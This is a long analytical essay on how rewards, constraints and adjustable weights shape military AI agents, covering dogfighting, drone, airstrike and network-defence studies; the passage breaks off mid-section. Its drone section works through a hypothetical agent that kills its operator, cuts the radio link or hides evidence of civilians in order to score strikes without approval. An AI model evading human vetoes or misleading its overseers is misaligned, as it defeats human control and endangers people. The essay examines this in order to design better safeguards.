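Heron Systems, a small American company, built the winning agent, Falco, which beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 to 4 in the final. Falco then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a weapons school graduate with more than 2,000 flight hours. It won mostly with accurate shots as the two aircraft first met nose to nose. Banger said afterwards that the training rules build habits, so he was not comfortable flying where he might hit something or taking a head-on shot, and "the AI would exploit that".

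The hard deck, by contrast, did count in the score, and an agent that flew below it lost. In the earlier trials Heron's agents still did so in almost half of defensive situations. Heron focused on the problem for the last trial, and when Banger took the fifth fight down towards the hard deck, Falco stayed above it. Heron had to work hard to teach even a rule that the score enforced, and the contest gave it no reason to work on the two rules that the score left out.

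Whether leaving out these limits was a mistake depends on what the agent is for. They protect pilots in training and would not apply in real combat, and Banger said that in a war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that head-on shot. An agent that practises beside crewed aircraft would need them. In both cases the rules protect one's own side, not civilians.

### What Lockheed Martin rewarded

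Pope and colleagues, who built the runner-up, published every term of its reward function. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that the 102 agents in Falco's practice league had "different reward structures" but gave no formula.

Lockheed Martin's agent combined three flying policies with a selector that chose among them ten times a second. One policy earned points for getting behind the opponent, where the opponent can do little to escape. The other two, called "shooters", instead lost points for pointing away from the opponent. They also gained points for holding the opponent in their damage cone and lost points for being in the opponent's cone or flying low. Nothing in their reward depended on the side they attacked from, so the shooters learned to attack from every direction, including head-on.

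The first flying policy loses up to 2 points per step for coming within about 800 feet of the opponent, but only when it is behind the opponent. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from overshooting and giving up its position, not to enforce safe separation, so it doesn't apply to a head-on pass at 200 feet.

The selector's reward gives the agent up to 5 points per step for having the opponent in its cone and deducts up to 5 for being in the opponent's, so damage given and damage taken count about equally. It also deducts up to 4 points for flying low. That penalty starts roughly 400 feet above the hard deck and is almost at its maximum 200 feet above it, which gives the agent a margin.

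Pope and colleagues tested successive versions of the agent in 300 fights each. The version they entered never lost by breaking the hard deck. A version whose selector had no altitude penalty lost three fights that way, but so did another version with the penalty. The selector's penalty therefore made no clear difference, probably because the flying policies had already learned to stay high.

A different gap hurt Lockheed Martin's team in the final. Its agent landed 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, and tended to break off inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. Falco kept shooting and often survived with little health left. Pope and colleagues suspect two of their own choices. They gave aircraft ten times the normal health in training to make fights last longer, and they left the opponent's remaining health out of both the agent's inputs and its reward. They concluded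 that they had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories". An omission can therefore make an agent too cautious as well as too aggressive. DeMay and colleagues warn more generally that shaped rewards are prone to encourage behaviour their designers did not intend.

### Bringing the rules back for real flight

In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. The Pentagon counts 21 test flights up to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, Kohler (2024)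 reports for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought crewed F-16s, starting with defensive manoeuvres and ending with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots in the cockpit never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials kept the win-loss record secret, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

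The Washington Times (2024) points out that the agent in the 2020 simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. For the X-62A, the Pentagon said the team developed ways to "train and test" agents for compliance with such rules. It listed safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and three ethical requirements, which were combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Only the last sounds as if it might protect bystanders, and the Pentagon's summary does not define it.

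Developers can write a rule into a learning agent's reward, impose it as a constraint in training, enforce it with a filter that overrides the agent, or make it a test the agent has to pass. Public accounts give some evidence of each approach.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent trained this way has no reason to limit its turns to protect the aircraft. Engineers added structural limits before live flight. The article says that training rewarded agents for doing the right thing and corrected them for doing the wrong thing, but it doesn't say whether the structural limits were enforced through points or, if so, how many points an agent lost for a breach.

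The clearest case of a constraint comes from Shield AI, the company that bought Heron in 2021. In early flights, pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so they suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says that engineers built "this constraint" into training and that precision and safety improved at once. The company does not say whether the constraint was a fixed limit or one more penalty in the reward.

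Filters work outside the agent. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips", code meant to keep the aircraft within its permitted flight envelope, prevent collisions and control the use of weapons. Johns Hopkins APL says it implemented training rules and safety protocols while building the software that connects every developer's agent to the aircraft.

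*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one way such a filter can work, using a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. A separate safety system leaves the network in control until a collision threatens, then changes its commands. Some filters also calculate where the aircraft would go if a backup controller took over, and step in while that path is still safe. Such a filter can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for the aircraft and hazards in its model. None of the accounts of the flights says whether the X-62A used this design.

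The tests before flight judged combat performance and safety separately, so an agent could not make up for a near miss with extra kills, whatever its training reward looked like. Shield AI expected an agent to destroy its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage, and to be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it started at a disadvantage. A fight had to stop if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another, twice the distance that the ordinary training rule requires.

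The accounts leave out whether an agent lost points in training for breaking the 500-foot or 135-degree rule, and how many. A speaker in DARPA's video said the campaign produced no violations of the training rules. That is a good safety record for the whole system, but it doesn't show whether the agents had learned the rules or the filters kept stopping them. An outsider would need to know how often the filters intervened, and no public account gives that number. The difference would matter most if engineers moved an agent to an aircraft with different filters.

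### Limits that belong to the aircraft

The X-62A has since taken on tasks beyond dogfighting. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on it, according to Army Recognition. In the 27 intercepts in April 2026, the X-62A pursued a real T-38 jet using live infrared data, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

A second experiment at the time, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to missing rules. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the Air Force installed an agent from an outside supplier and evaluated updated safety constraints, which are supposed to keep autonomous systems within limits that an operator sets. The article doesn't give the limits or the results. The approach is attractive to a buyer, who may never see a supplier's reward formula,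 because if the aircraft enforces the limits, the buyer can test them once and then test each new agent against them.

But a filter can enforce only what it can measure. The AlphaDogfight simulator supplied the exact distance between two aircraft, whereas a real aircraft has to estimate it from a sensor. A rule such as "fire only at an identified enemy" is even harder to enforce, because an aircraft's position doesn't show who is flying it. For its next programme, on combat beyond visual range, DARPA plans to use the modified F-16s that began AI-controlled flights in 2026. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing the programme, said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

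### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story about a rule missing from a military agent's score is about a drone turning on its operator in a simulation that nobody ran. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator...* reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and that the case was a hypothetical one from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

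In the story, a drone earns points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gives the final yes or no. The operator sometimes says no, which keeps the drone from earning points, so it kills the operator. When the trainers take away points for killing the operator, the drone instead destroys the communication tower the operator uses to reach it.

The story is useful as a puzzle about scoring, though it is not evidence about real drones. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would forbid strikes on three of them. The drone cannot fire at a site if the operator says no, but it may fire if it receives no answer.

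| Plan | Sites destroyed | Friendly people killed | Strikes without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill the operator first | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Destroy the empty tower first | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If only sites count, obeying earns 70 points and each of the other plans earns 100. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator reduces that plan to 50 points but leaves the tower plan at 100. A second penalty of 50, for destroying the tower, makes obeying the best of the three. But the drone could still earn 100 points by flying behind a ridge where the radio does not reach, which carries no penalty. Each new penalty covers only one way of cutting off the operator's orders, and the drone still gains 30 points by using any way that isn't penalized.

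Keeping separate scores does not automatically solve this. Suppose the designers record sites destroyed and friendly deaths as two objectives. The tower plan destroys 10 sites with no friendly deaths, while obeying destroys 7 with none. The tower plan dominates, so obeying is not on the Pareto front, and a commander choosing among the best trade-offs would never see it.

Adding the last column changes the result, because killing the operator, destroying the tower and hiding behind the ridge all lead to ten strikes without approval, while obeying leads to none. This objective works because it counts the strikes the operator is there to prevent, rather than only the ways of getting round the operator that someone thought of.

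A single weighted score could include the same count of unapproved strikes, but it would need to deduct more than 3 points for each one. At 2 points, destroying the tower still earns 100 − 20 = 80, more than the 70 for obeying, while at 4 points it earns only 60. A constraint of zero unapproved strikes does not depend on finding the right deduction, and a tester can check it directly. So most of the improvement comes from counting unapproved strikes, and keeping that count separate from the reward adds protection against a badly chosen weight.

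The War Zone raised a more basic objection to the story, asking why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. The flaw in the numerical example is that the drone can treat silence as permission. If its weapons could not fire without a fresh approval signal, it could not destroy any sites after cutting off the operator. Real test programmes put safeguards outside the agent. In July 2023, two months after Hamilton's talk, an agent flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jet for three hours under what the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* calls a "multi-layer safety framework".

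Even an approval lock and all three scores would not penalize a drone for misleading its operator. Suppose the drone also reports what it sees, and the operator relies on those reports. A drone that left out evidence of a nearby village might get approval for all ten strikes. It would destroy ten sites, kill no friendly people and make no unapproved strikes, so it would dominate the obedient plan on the objectives in the table. The designers could add an objective for accurate reporting or for civilian harm, but someone would have to think of it first.

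Such reasoning has limits when applied to current agents, because an agent can learn to exploit only what its simulator contains, and only if it happens to try it during training. AlphaDogfight had no operator, radio or tower, so nothing like Hamilton's story could have happened there. Its missing rules were also easy to identify and score, since every fighter pilot knew them and the simulator already tracked the necessary distances and angles.

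Fixing gaps one at a time can work in those conditions. Pilots aboard the X-62A noticed that the agent closed in too fast, and engineers corrected it between flights. But testers using a simulator without civilians get no such warning.

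## Agents whose priorities can be changed: Swedish pilot training and British cyber defence

If an agent is trained on a fixed score and an instructor finds it too reckless an opponent for a new pilot, an engineer has to change the penalties and retrain it. In 2019 Källström and Heintz, in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single policy that takes the weights on its objectives as an input, so the instructor can change them after training. Both worked at Linköping University in Sweden, and Källström also worked for Saab. In 2024 engineers at the British company Roke tried adjustable priorities on agents that defend computer networks. Newer methods have followed, but these two projects published enough figures to show how changing the weights affected an agent's behaviour.

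### One policy for a range of weights

The simulator that Källström and Heintz built returns a list of events, with one entry for each objective, such as a step taken, an item collected or a collision. The agent then adds these up into a reward using its own weights, whereas an ordinary training simulator returns a reward that is already calculated.

Before each training episode, the program draws new weights at random from a permitted range. It uses them to compute the reward and also feeds them to the neural network, along with a description of the situation. The network trains on similar situations under many different weights and learns which action suits which weights. After training, a user enters weights and the network acts on them without further learning.

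The learning algorithm still receives a single number at each step, so most standard algorithms work. The drawback is that the agent still optimises a weighted sum, which rules out some reasonable compromises.

Källström and Heintz first tried this on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent had to collect two items on opposite sides of a road with moving cars. It could break the traffic rules by crossing the road, or take a longer way round. Each item earned 50 points, and the user could change the penalties for everything else.

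| Setting | Cost of a step | Extra cost of a step on the road | Cost of a collision | Average steps | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 20 | 50 | 28.6 | 0.00 |
| Slow and safe | 1 | 0 | 50 | 25.3 | 0.26 |
| Fast and safe | 5 | 0 | 50 | 20.9 | 0.44 |
| Always fast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.2 | 2.14 |

Under "always fast", the penalty for a collision is no more than that for one step of delay, and the agent hit about two cars per trip. Under "slow and safe", the penalty equals that for 50 steps of delay, the maximum length of an episode, but the agent still averaged about 0.25 collisions per trip. An agent trained only for that setting averaged 0.15, so the adjustable agent gave up some safety for its flexibility. Collisions nearly disappeared only when the agent was also given a penalty for stepping on the road.

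The adjustable agent trained for 20 million steps, compared with 10 million for each of the four single-purpose agents it was meant to replace. It sometimes did as well or better. The agent trained only for "always fast", for example, got stuck in a habit of taking the long way round and averaged 28.7 steps.

Weights can also be negative. In another test, the agent and a scripted player collected coloured items, and the user could set how much the agent valued the other player's success, from −20 to +20. The other player wanted the red items. The agent took an average of 1.43 of the three red items when this value was negative and red items carried a high reward, and 0.06 when the value was positive and red items carried no reward. An instructor could use such a setting to match an opponent to a student's ability.

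### An airstrike with adjustable risk

The next year, Källström and Heintz applied the method to an airstrike in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulator that is part of an operational pilot training system. A strike aircraft flies towards a target protected by an air defence system. An escort carries a jammer, which makes it harder for the radar to locate the two aircraft. The jammer works best when the escort, the strike aircraft and the target are in line, but lining up takes time.

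Every second, each aircraft receives a reward with three terms:

- **Time** is −1.
- **Safety** is −0.2 times the distance between the escort and its assigned place, 5 kilometres behind the strike aircraft, plus up to 0.5 for keeping the jammer pointed at both the strike aircraft and the target.
- **Target** is the distance by which the aircraft came closer to the target during that second.

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, combines them:

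reward = θ·time + (1 − θ)·safety + target

Before each of the 50,000 training episodes, the program drew θ at random between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, a point of safety counts as much as four points of time, and at 0.8 the reverse is true.

The target term has no adjustable weight, but it hardly affects the trade-off. Källström and Heintz did not discount later rewards, so the term adds up to an aircraft's distance from the target at the start minus its distance at the end. A flight ends when the strike aircraft comes within 10 kilometres of the target, so every strike aircraft that gets there from a given starting point collects about the same total, whatever its route. The term helps the agent learn without changing which successful route is best.

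After training, they ran 1,000 simulations at each of three settings.

| θ | Safety score | Time score | Average flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −358 ± 271 | −396 ± 77 | 198 seconds |
| 0.5 | −400 ± 273 | −350 ± 57 | 175 seconds |
| 0.8 | −485 ± 312 | −339 ± 56 | 170 seconds |

The last column is calculated from the time scores. Each aircraft loses one point a second and no flight lasts longer than 300 seconds, so a score of −396 must be the total for both aircraft. Dividing the 396 lost points by two gives a flight of 198 seconds.

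Both scores move in the intended direction, but very unevenly. Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.5 saves 23 seconds and lowers the safety score by about 40 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 saves only 5 more seconds and lowers the safety score by about another 85 points. An instructor who saw only the values of θ would have no reason to expect this difference.

At the top setting, θ = 0.8, the agent may not have learned the best behaviour for its weights. Its behaviour there scores 0.8 × (−339) + 0.2 × (−485) = −368 on time and safety. Under the same weights, its behaviour at θ = 0.5 scores 0.8 × (−350) + 0.2 × (−400) = −360, which is better. The gap is small compared with the spreads in the table and could be noise. Much of the spread probably comes from the random starting positions, since some flights begin farther from the target or with the aircraft farther apart.

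In one illustrated flight, the agents at 0.2 lined up before they entered the range of the air defences and finished in 179 seconds. At 0.8, they entered before they had lined up properly and finished in 141 seconds.

A given θ does not guarantee a particular level of safety, because the same setting can produce different behaviour in agents trained differently. Källström and Heintz also trained agents with an older algorithm that does not take the other aircraft's view into account during learning. At 0.2, their most cautious setting, these agents scored −507 on safety, which is worse than the −485 that the better-trained agents scored at their most hurried setting.

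"Safety" here means the safety of the two aircraft, which the score measures only indirectly, through their positions and not through missiles or hits. The experiment provides no information about collateral risk, because the flight ends before anyone releases a weapon and there are no people near the target. It does show that one agent can fly with different levels of tolerance for its own losses, which is useful in a training opponent.

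### Defending a network that people are still using

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, studied a similar problem at Roke, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. In their simulated network, an intruder tries to reach an important server while ordinary users work. The defending agent can reimage a machine (restore it from a clean copy), which removes the intruder but also shuts down services that the users need.

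| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Intruder has access to a user's machine or a minor operational machine | −0.1 |
| Intruder has access to an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 |
| Intruder disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| Defender reimages a machine | −1 |
| A user can reach a port (an access point for a service) on a randomly chosen machine | +1 |

In the main experiment, the first four rows add up to a defence score and the last row is a separate service score. Users can choose how to weigh defence against service. But the defence score is a hand-tuned sum in which one disruption of the operational server always counts as much as ten reimagings. The safety term in the Swedish airstrike also fixes the relative weights of formation and jamming. Designers who separate objectives still have to decide which weights users can change and which are fixed.

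The users in this game work on the defender's own network, so lost service is one of the defender's losses and does not measure harm to outsiders.

In an early version of the game, the intrusion and disruption objectives conflicted too little to be interesting. The agent achieved the best possible result on disruption every time. O'Driscoll and colleagues therefore made the network harder to defend by increasing the user machines from five to nine and the enterprise servers from three to six. Whether two objectives conflict can depend on how demanding the simulated scenario is.

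### Eleven policies, or one that takes requests

A Pareto front is useful to a decision-maker only if someone has found the policies on it. O'Driscoll and colleagues compared two ways to find them.

O'Driscoll and colleagues' first method, multi-objective proximal policy optimisation (MOPPO), produces one policy per training run. During training, it predicts the future reward for each objective separately and combines the predictions using weights the designer fixed in advance. They trained eleven policies, shifting the weight from defence to service in steps of 0.1. Each policy took about 4 hours to train, so the full set took about 44.

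The other method, a Pareto-conditioned network (PCN), uses a single network that takes a target defence score, a target service score and a time limit from the user, then selects actions aimed at meeting them. It learns from past episodes which actions came before which results. Training took about 48 hours.

A commander might find it easier to ask the PCN for a result than to choose a weight. But when O'Driscoll and colleagues asked it for the eleven results that the separate policies had achieved, it typically returned much the same scores whatever they asked for, with large variations from run to run. This is probably because the game involves a lot of luck. The intruder wanders at random, and the service score depends on which machine the program happens to sample. The network learned to copy the actions from episodes that went well, even when they went well by chance.

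The separate policies did much better. O'Driscoll and colleagues print their average scores without the weights, but in an order that matches their description of the front:

| Weight on service | Defence score | Service score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
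| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 |
| 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 |
| 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Raising the weight on service from 0 to 0.6 doubles the service score and lowers the defence score by 473 points. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds only 681 more points of service and lowers the defence score by 3,417, because the intruder gets to disrupt the operational server. Many people who saw this table would choose a weight near 0.6, without having to say how many points of defence they would trade for a point of service. The strongest practical argument for learning a whole front is that users can choose between results this way, after training, and see what they would give up with each alternative.

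The table also contains two policies that do not belong on a Pareto front. The policy at 0.3 beats the one at 0.4 on both scores, and the policy at 0.2 beats the one at 0.1. An operator who raised the weight on service from 0.3 to 0.4 would have got worse service and worse defence. A display that showed only the weights would not have revealed either case. Chance in training, or in the 1,000 test runs behind each average, could explain both.

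O'Driscoll and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Chebyshev method instead of a weighted sum. More of the policies clustered at the extremes, but a few scored slightly higher than before.

### The comparison with a single reward

Separate objectives also helped in a test with fixed priorities. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained ordinary agents on the sum of the penalties for intrusion, disruption and reimaging. They trained others with MOPPO on the same penalties, split into two equally weighted objectives. The agents with two objectives learned about 30% faster and ended with a reward about 17% higher, averaged over ten training runs.

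With equal weights, both kinds of agent were pursuing the same total, so the gain must have come from how they learned, not from a better choice of priorities. O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that one objective was much easier to learn than the other, and that separating them let the agent master the easier one early. The agents did reach their final level on disruption sooner than on intrusion. This result gives engineers a reason to keep objectives separate during training even if the final agent will have fixed weights, though the evidence comes from one game and one kind of opponent.

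Having several policies also makes it possible to switch between them during an incident. In one demonstration, the program switched from the defence-only policy to the service-only policy halfway through a run, and in another run it did the reverse. The agent's actions and scores changed visibly both times.

### Testing whether the weights work

An on-screen control may do little, or the opposite of what its label suggests. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual quality measures can miss this. The work was partly supported by a research chair whose partners include Dassault Aviation, Naval Group and the French defence innovation agency.

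They trained three kinds of agent on three video games. One kind took weights as an input, and the other two ignored them. They compared the agents by hypervolume, the coverage measure that Shah and Jeewa used. In the game Snake, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights scored 1.17 and the adjustable agent scored 1.02. In a team battle game, the scores were 1.33 and 0.37. In both games, a buyer choosing by hypervolume would have picked the agent that ignored the weights.

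De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a more direct test. They run the agent at many different weights, rank the runs by the weight on one objective and again by the result on that objective, and measure how closely the two orders agree. The score is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With 30 sets of weights, the adjustable agent scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the three objectives in Tetris. In the battle game it scored 0.06 on the objective concerning towers, so that weight had practically no effect. In Snake it scored −0.66 on one objective, so giving that objective more weight tended to produce less of it.

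The eleven Roke policies do very well on this test, scoring 0.99 for both defence and service, because the two orders match except for one swapped pair on each objective. But the table contains two faulty settings despite these high scores, so the particular setting that someone intends to use still needs to be tested.

An earlier Swedish experiment shows that an adjustable agent can work at some settings and fail at another. In *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training*, Källström and Heintz (2019) used the software behind Saab's Gripen simulators to train an aircraft to reach a target beyond an air defence system with a range of 20 kilometres. A weight between 0.75 and 1 set the value of time against the danger of entering that range. They trained five adjustable agents and tested them at three settings. At 0.95 and 0.85, the agents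 roughly matched those trained for a single setting. At 0.75, the most cautious setting, one of the five never reached the target, a failure that tests at the other two settings would not have revealed.

As printed, the reward formula multiplies a negative penalty for entering missile range by a negative weight, which would reward the aircraft for flying into danger. Someone checking the agent from this formula alone would have expected the wrong behaviour. The aircraft learned to fly around the centre of the threat area, so the program presumably used the opposite sign.

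The number of weight combinations to test grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. At 4 hours per policy, training one for each combination of four weights would take 48 days. A single adjustable policy avoids most of that training, but every combination still needs testing because each can produce different behaviour.

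### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent general methods cover the range of weights more finely. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that one network cannot serve every set of priorities well. They instead train a network that generates the parameters of a separate policy for each set of priority weights. On a navigation task and several simulated robots, this method found better and more closely spaced trade-offs than earlier ones. The method still maximises a weighted sum, and it makes testing harder because almost every setting produces a neural network that nobody has run before.

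The original Swedish scheme is also still used in civilian work. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes a truck's driving policy trained by changing the weights on its objectives from episode to episode.

Combat agents can also vary their behaviour by switching between separately trained policies. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) describes agents with one policy for attacking, one for gaining a position behind the enemy and one for fleeing. A commander policy chooses among them, and teams of ten won 80% of their fights against ten opponents that mixed the three at fixed rates. Testers can examine the three policies one by one, which is easier than examining a continuous range of behaviour, but an instructor who wants a slightly more cautious opponent has no weight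 to adjust.

The closest successor to the Roke work comes from the American company Kitware, with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family of simulated networks. It leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a second policy that favours actions protecting chosen servers, such as those holding confidential data. At each step, the system follows the protective policy with an adjustable probability α, and otherwise follows the original agent.

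Giving more weight to protection lowered the agent's ordinary reward much more against one kind of attacker than another. When the attacker targeted the protected servers, raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowered the reward from −588 to −991. When the attacker targeted the operational server instead, the same change lowered it only from −729 to −804. The person who sets α usually won't know which kind of attacker to expect.

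Raising α above 0.5 also gave the critical servers little extra protection. When confidentiality was the priority, a combined measure of damage to those servers fell from 0.61 to 0.29 as α rose to 0.5. Raising α to 1 reduced it only to 0.27, while the ordinary reward fell to −3,648.

Mujtaba and colleagues therefore used a simple rule to set α. The rule switches α to 1 when a protected server has been hit and back to 0 when none is affected. Against the attacker that ignored the protected servers, the rule barely lowered the reward, which was −731. Against the other attacker, it did about as well as a constant α of 0.5. However, the rule reacts only after the damage has begun.

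Mujtaba and colleagues also compared these methods with retraining the agent on a reward that includes a bonus for protection. On the original network of 16 machines, retraining worked better than adjusting α, with damage of 0.27 and a reward of −723. On a network of 46 machines, agents retrained to keep services available took protective actions in 6% of steps, compared with 89% on the small network. They conclude that retraining fails on large networks, while their method remains stable.

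The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The main score counts how often the agent takes a protective action, and an agent with α at 0.5 will do so about half the time on a network of any size, because α sets that frequency. The damage figures are more informative, but mixed. On the 46-machine network, when availability was the priority, the switching rule kept damage to 0.08, compared with 0.48 for the retrained agents, but its ordinary reward was nearly four times as bad. When confidentiality was the priority, damage was almost the same under the two methods, at 0.31 and 0.32.

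### Who sets the weights

The instructor is the obvious person to set the weights in pilot training, because they know the student, see the result within minutes and can adjust the weights if the opponent turns out too timid or too bold.

Even there, engineers make much of the decision. Källström and Heintz chose what the safety term measures, scaled the terms so that none would dominate, and set the range of θ. An instructor who entered 0.95 would be using a value outside the range used to train the agent. Such a range can serve as a safeguard if someone with authority approves it. A headquarters could, for instance, permit values between 0.2 and 0.5 and let the unit choose within that range. It would have to approve test results as well as the numbers, because the same θ produced such different levels of safety in differently trained agents.

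Källström and Heintz repeat a distinction from the research literature. Sometimes nobody knows the priorities until the agent is in use. In other cases people know what they want but cannot put it into a formula, and do better to choose from several finished policies. Commanders are often in the second position. They can say whether a route is too dangerous but not what θ should be, so a table of results, like the one for the Roke policies, would help them more than a slider. The table should also show how much the results vary, because a commander has to decide about one mission, and both studies report averages over a thousand.

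O'Driscoll and colleagues imagine a higher-level program that would select a policy using intelligence about likely attacks and the current needs of users. Mujtaba and colleagues' switching rule is a simple version of this. It reacts faster than a person could, but it returns the decision to whoever wrote the rule. An attacker who knew the rule could also influence the choice by striking a protected server to draw the defender away from the operational one. Mujtaba and colleagues tested several attackers, but none that tried to exploit the switching rule.

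An agent may also take time to respond to new weights. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, the agent adapted after a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier moves. The lag hardly matters in Tetris, but an aircraft already inside missile range may have few safe options left by the time its behaviour changes.

None of these systems has a weight for civilian harm. If one did, setting it would be part of deciding on an attack, and the people who set it would share the duties under Article 57. They could not set it once for a whole campaign, because proportionality applies to each attack. A log of the settings would help an investigator establish who chose which trade-off, which is hard when the trade-off is written into training code. But an entry reading "0.8" would be useful only with a record of how the agent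 behaved at that setting in tests and whether the person who chose it had seen the results.

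## An air strike planner trained with explicit limits

A commander who sets a weight on safety cannot tell from it how many aircraft the agent will lose. CONCORD, the air strike planner trained in the simulator Command: Modern Operations, uses an explicit limit instead. A crewed aircraft may be lost, land short of fuel or enter closed airspace in at most 5% of missions. Bagci and colleagues trained seven learners on the same simulated strikes, six of them with some version of this limit. Most of the six broke it far less often than the seventh, but often because they did not attack. Some runs also stayed within 5% overall even though they flew dangerously in one of the five scenarios, because they flew safely in the other four.

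### One choice among 8,640 plans

CONCORD picks a complete plan in a single decision, and a script then flies it in the simulator. The policy receives 304 numbers describing the aircraft, the targets, the believed positions of the air defences, any closed airspace and the limits, and then makes six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| When a separate flight attacks the air defences | Before the strike aircraft set off, at the same time, or never |
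| Route of the strike aircraft | 12 corridors |
| Route of the flight attacking the defences | 12 corridors |
| Weapons | Close-in or long-range |
| Decoys | Yes or no |
| Share of defence sites that may survive if the strike is to go ahead | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% |

That makes 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 8,640 plans. The last choice determines whether the strike aircraft continue or turn back partway along their route. If a plan requires some of the defences to be gone but sends nobody to attack them, the strike can never go ahead, so the script doesn't launch it. As a result, 2,304 of the plans amount to standing down.

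Each mission returns two scores. The reward is a hand-tuned sum:

reward = 0.40·S + 0.35·V − 0.10·E − 0.08·U − 0.05·F + 0.02·T

S is the share of the target value destroyed and V is the share of crewed aircraft that survive. E is the share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of working defences. U measures the loss of expendable aircraft, F is the share of fuel used, and T is 1 if the weapons are released on time. Standing down earns about 0.34, nearly all of it for survival. A mission that destroyed every target and lost every crewed aircraft could earn up to 0.42. With six crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by 0.058 points, which the agent can make up by destroying another 15% of the target value.

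The second score, called the cost, is 1 if the mission breaks any of three limits and 0 otherwise:

- at least 90% of the crewed aircraft must survive;
- every surviving crewed aircraft must return with at least 15% of its fuel;
- no crewed aircraft may enter closed airspace.

A mission with a cost of 1 is a violation. Every scenario has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one is enough for a violation. Losing all six also gives a cost of 1, because the cost does not measure severity. The reward counts lost aircraft too, but has no term for closed airspace.

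### Three meanings of a limit

Planners can check some limits before takeoff. The geometry of a planned strike route shows whether it crosses closed airspace, so the program can rule out every plan in which it does. This check covers only the strike aircraft, so the flight that attacks the defences may still stray into closed airspace, depending on how the fight develops.

Losses depend on chance, so a limit on them has to be a rate. Bagci and colleagues chose 5% and use an invented example to show that this number alone doesn't determine what a planner should do. In the example, a planner faces two situations, A and B, equally often and has three plans.

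| Plan | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Stand down | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

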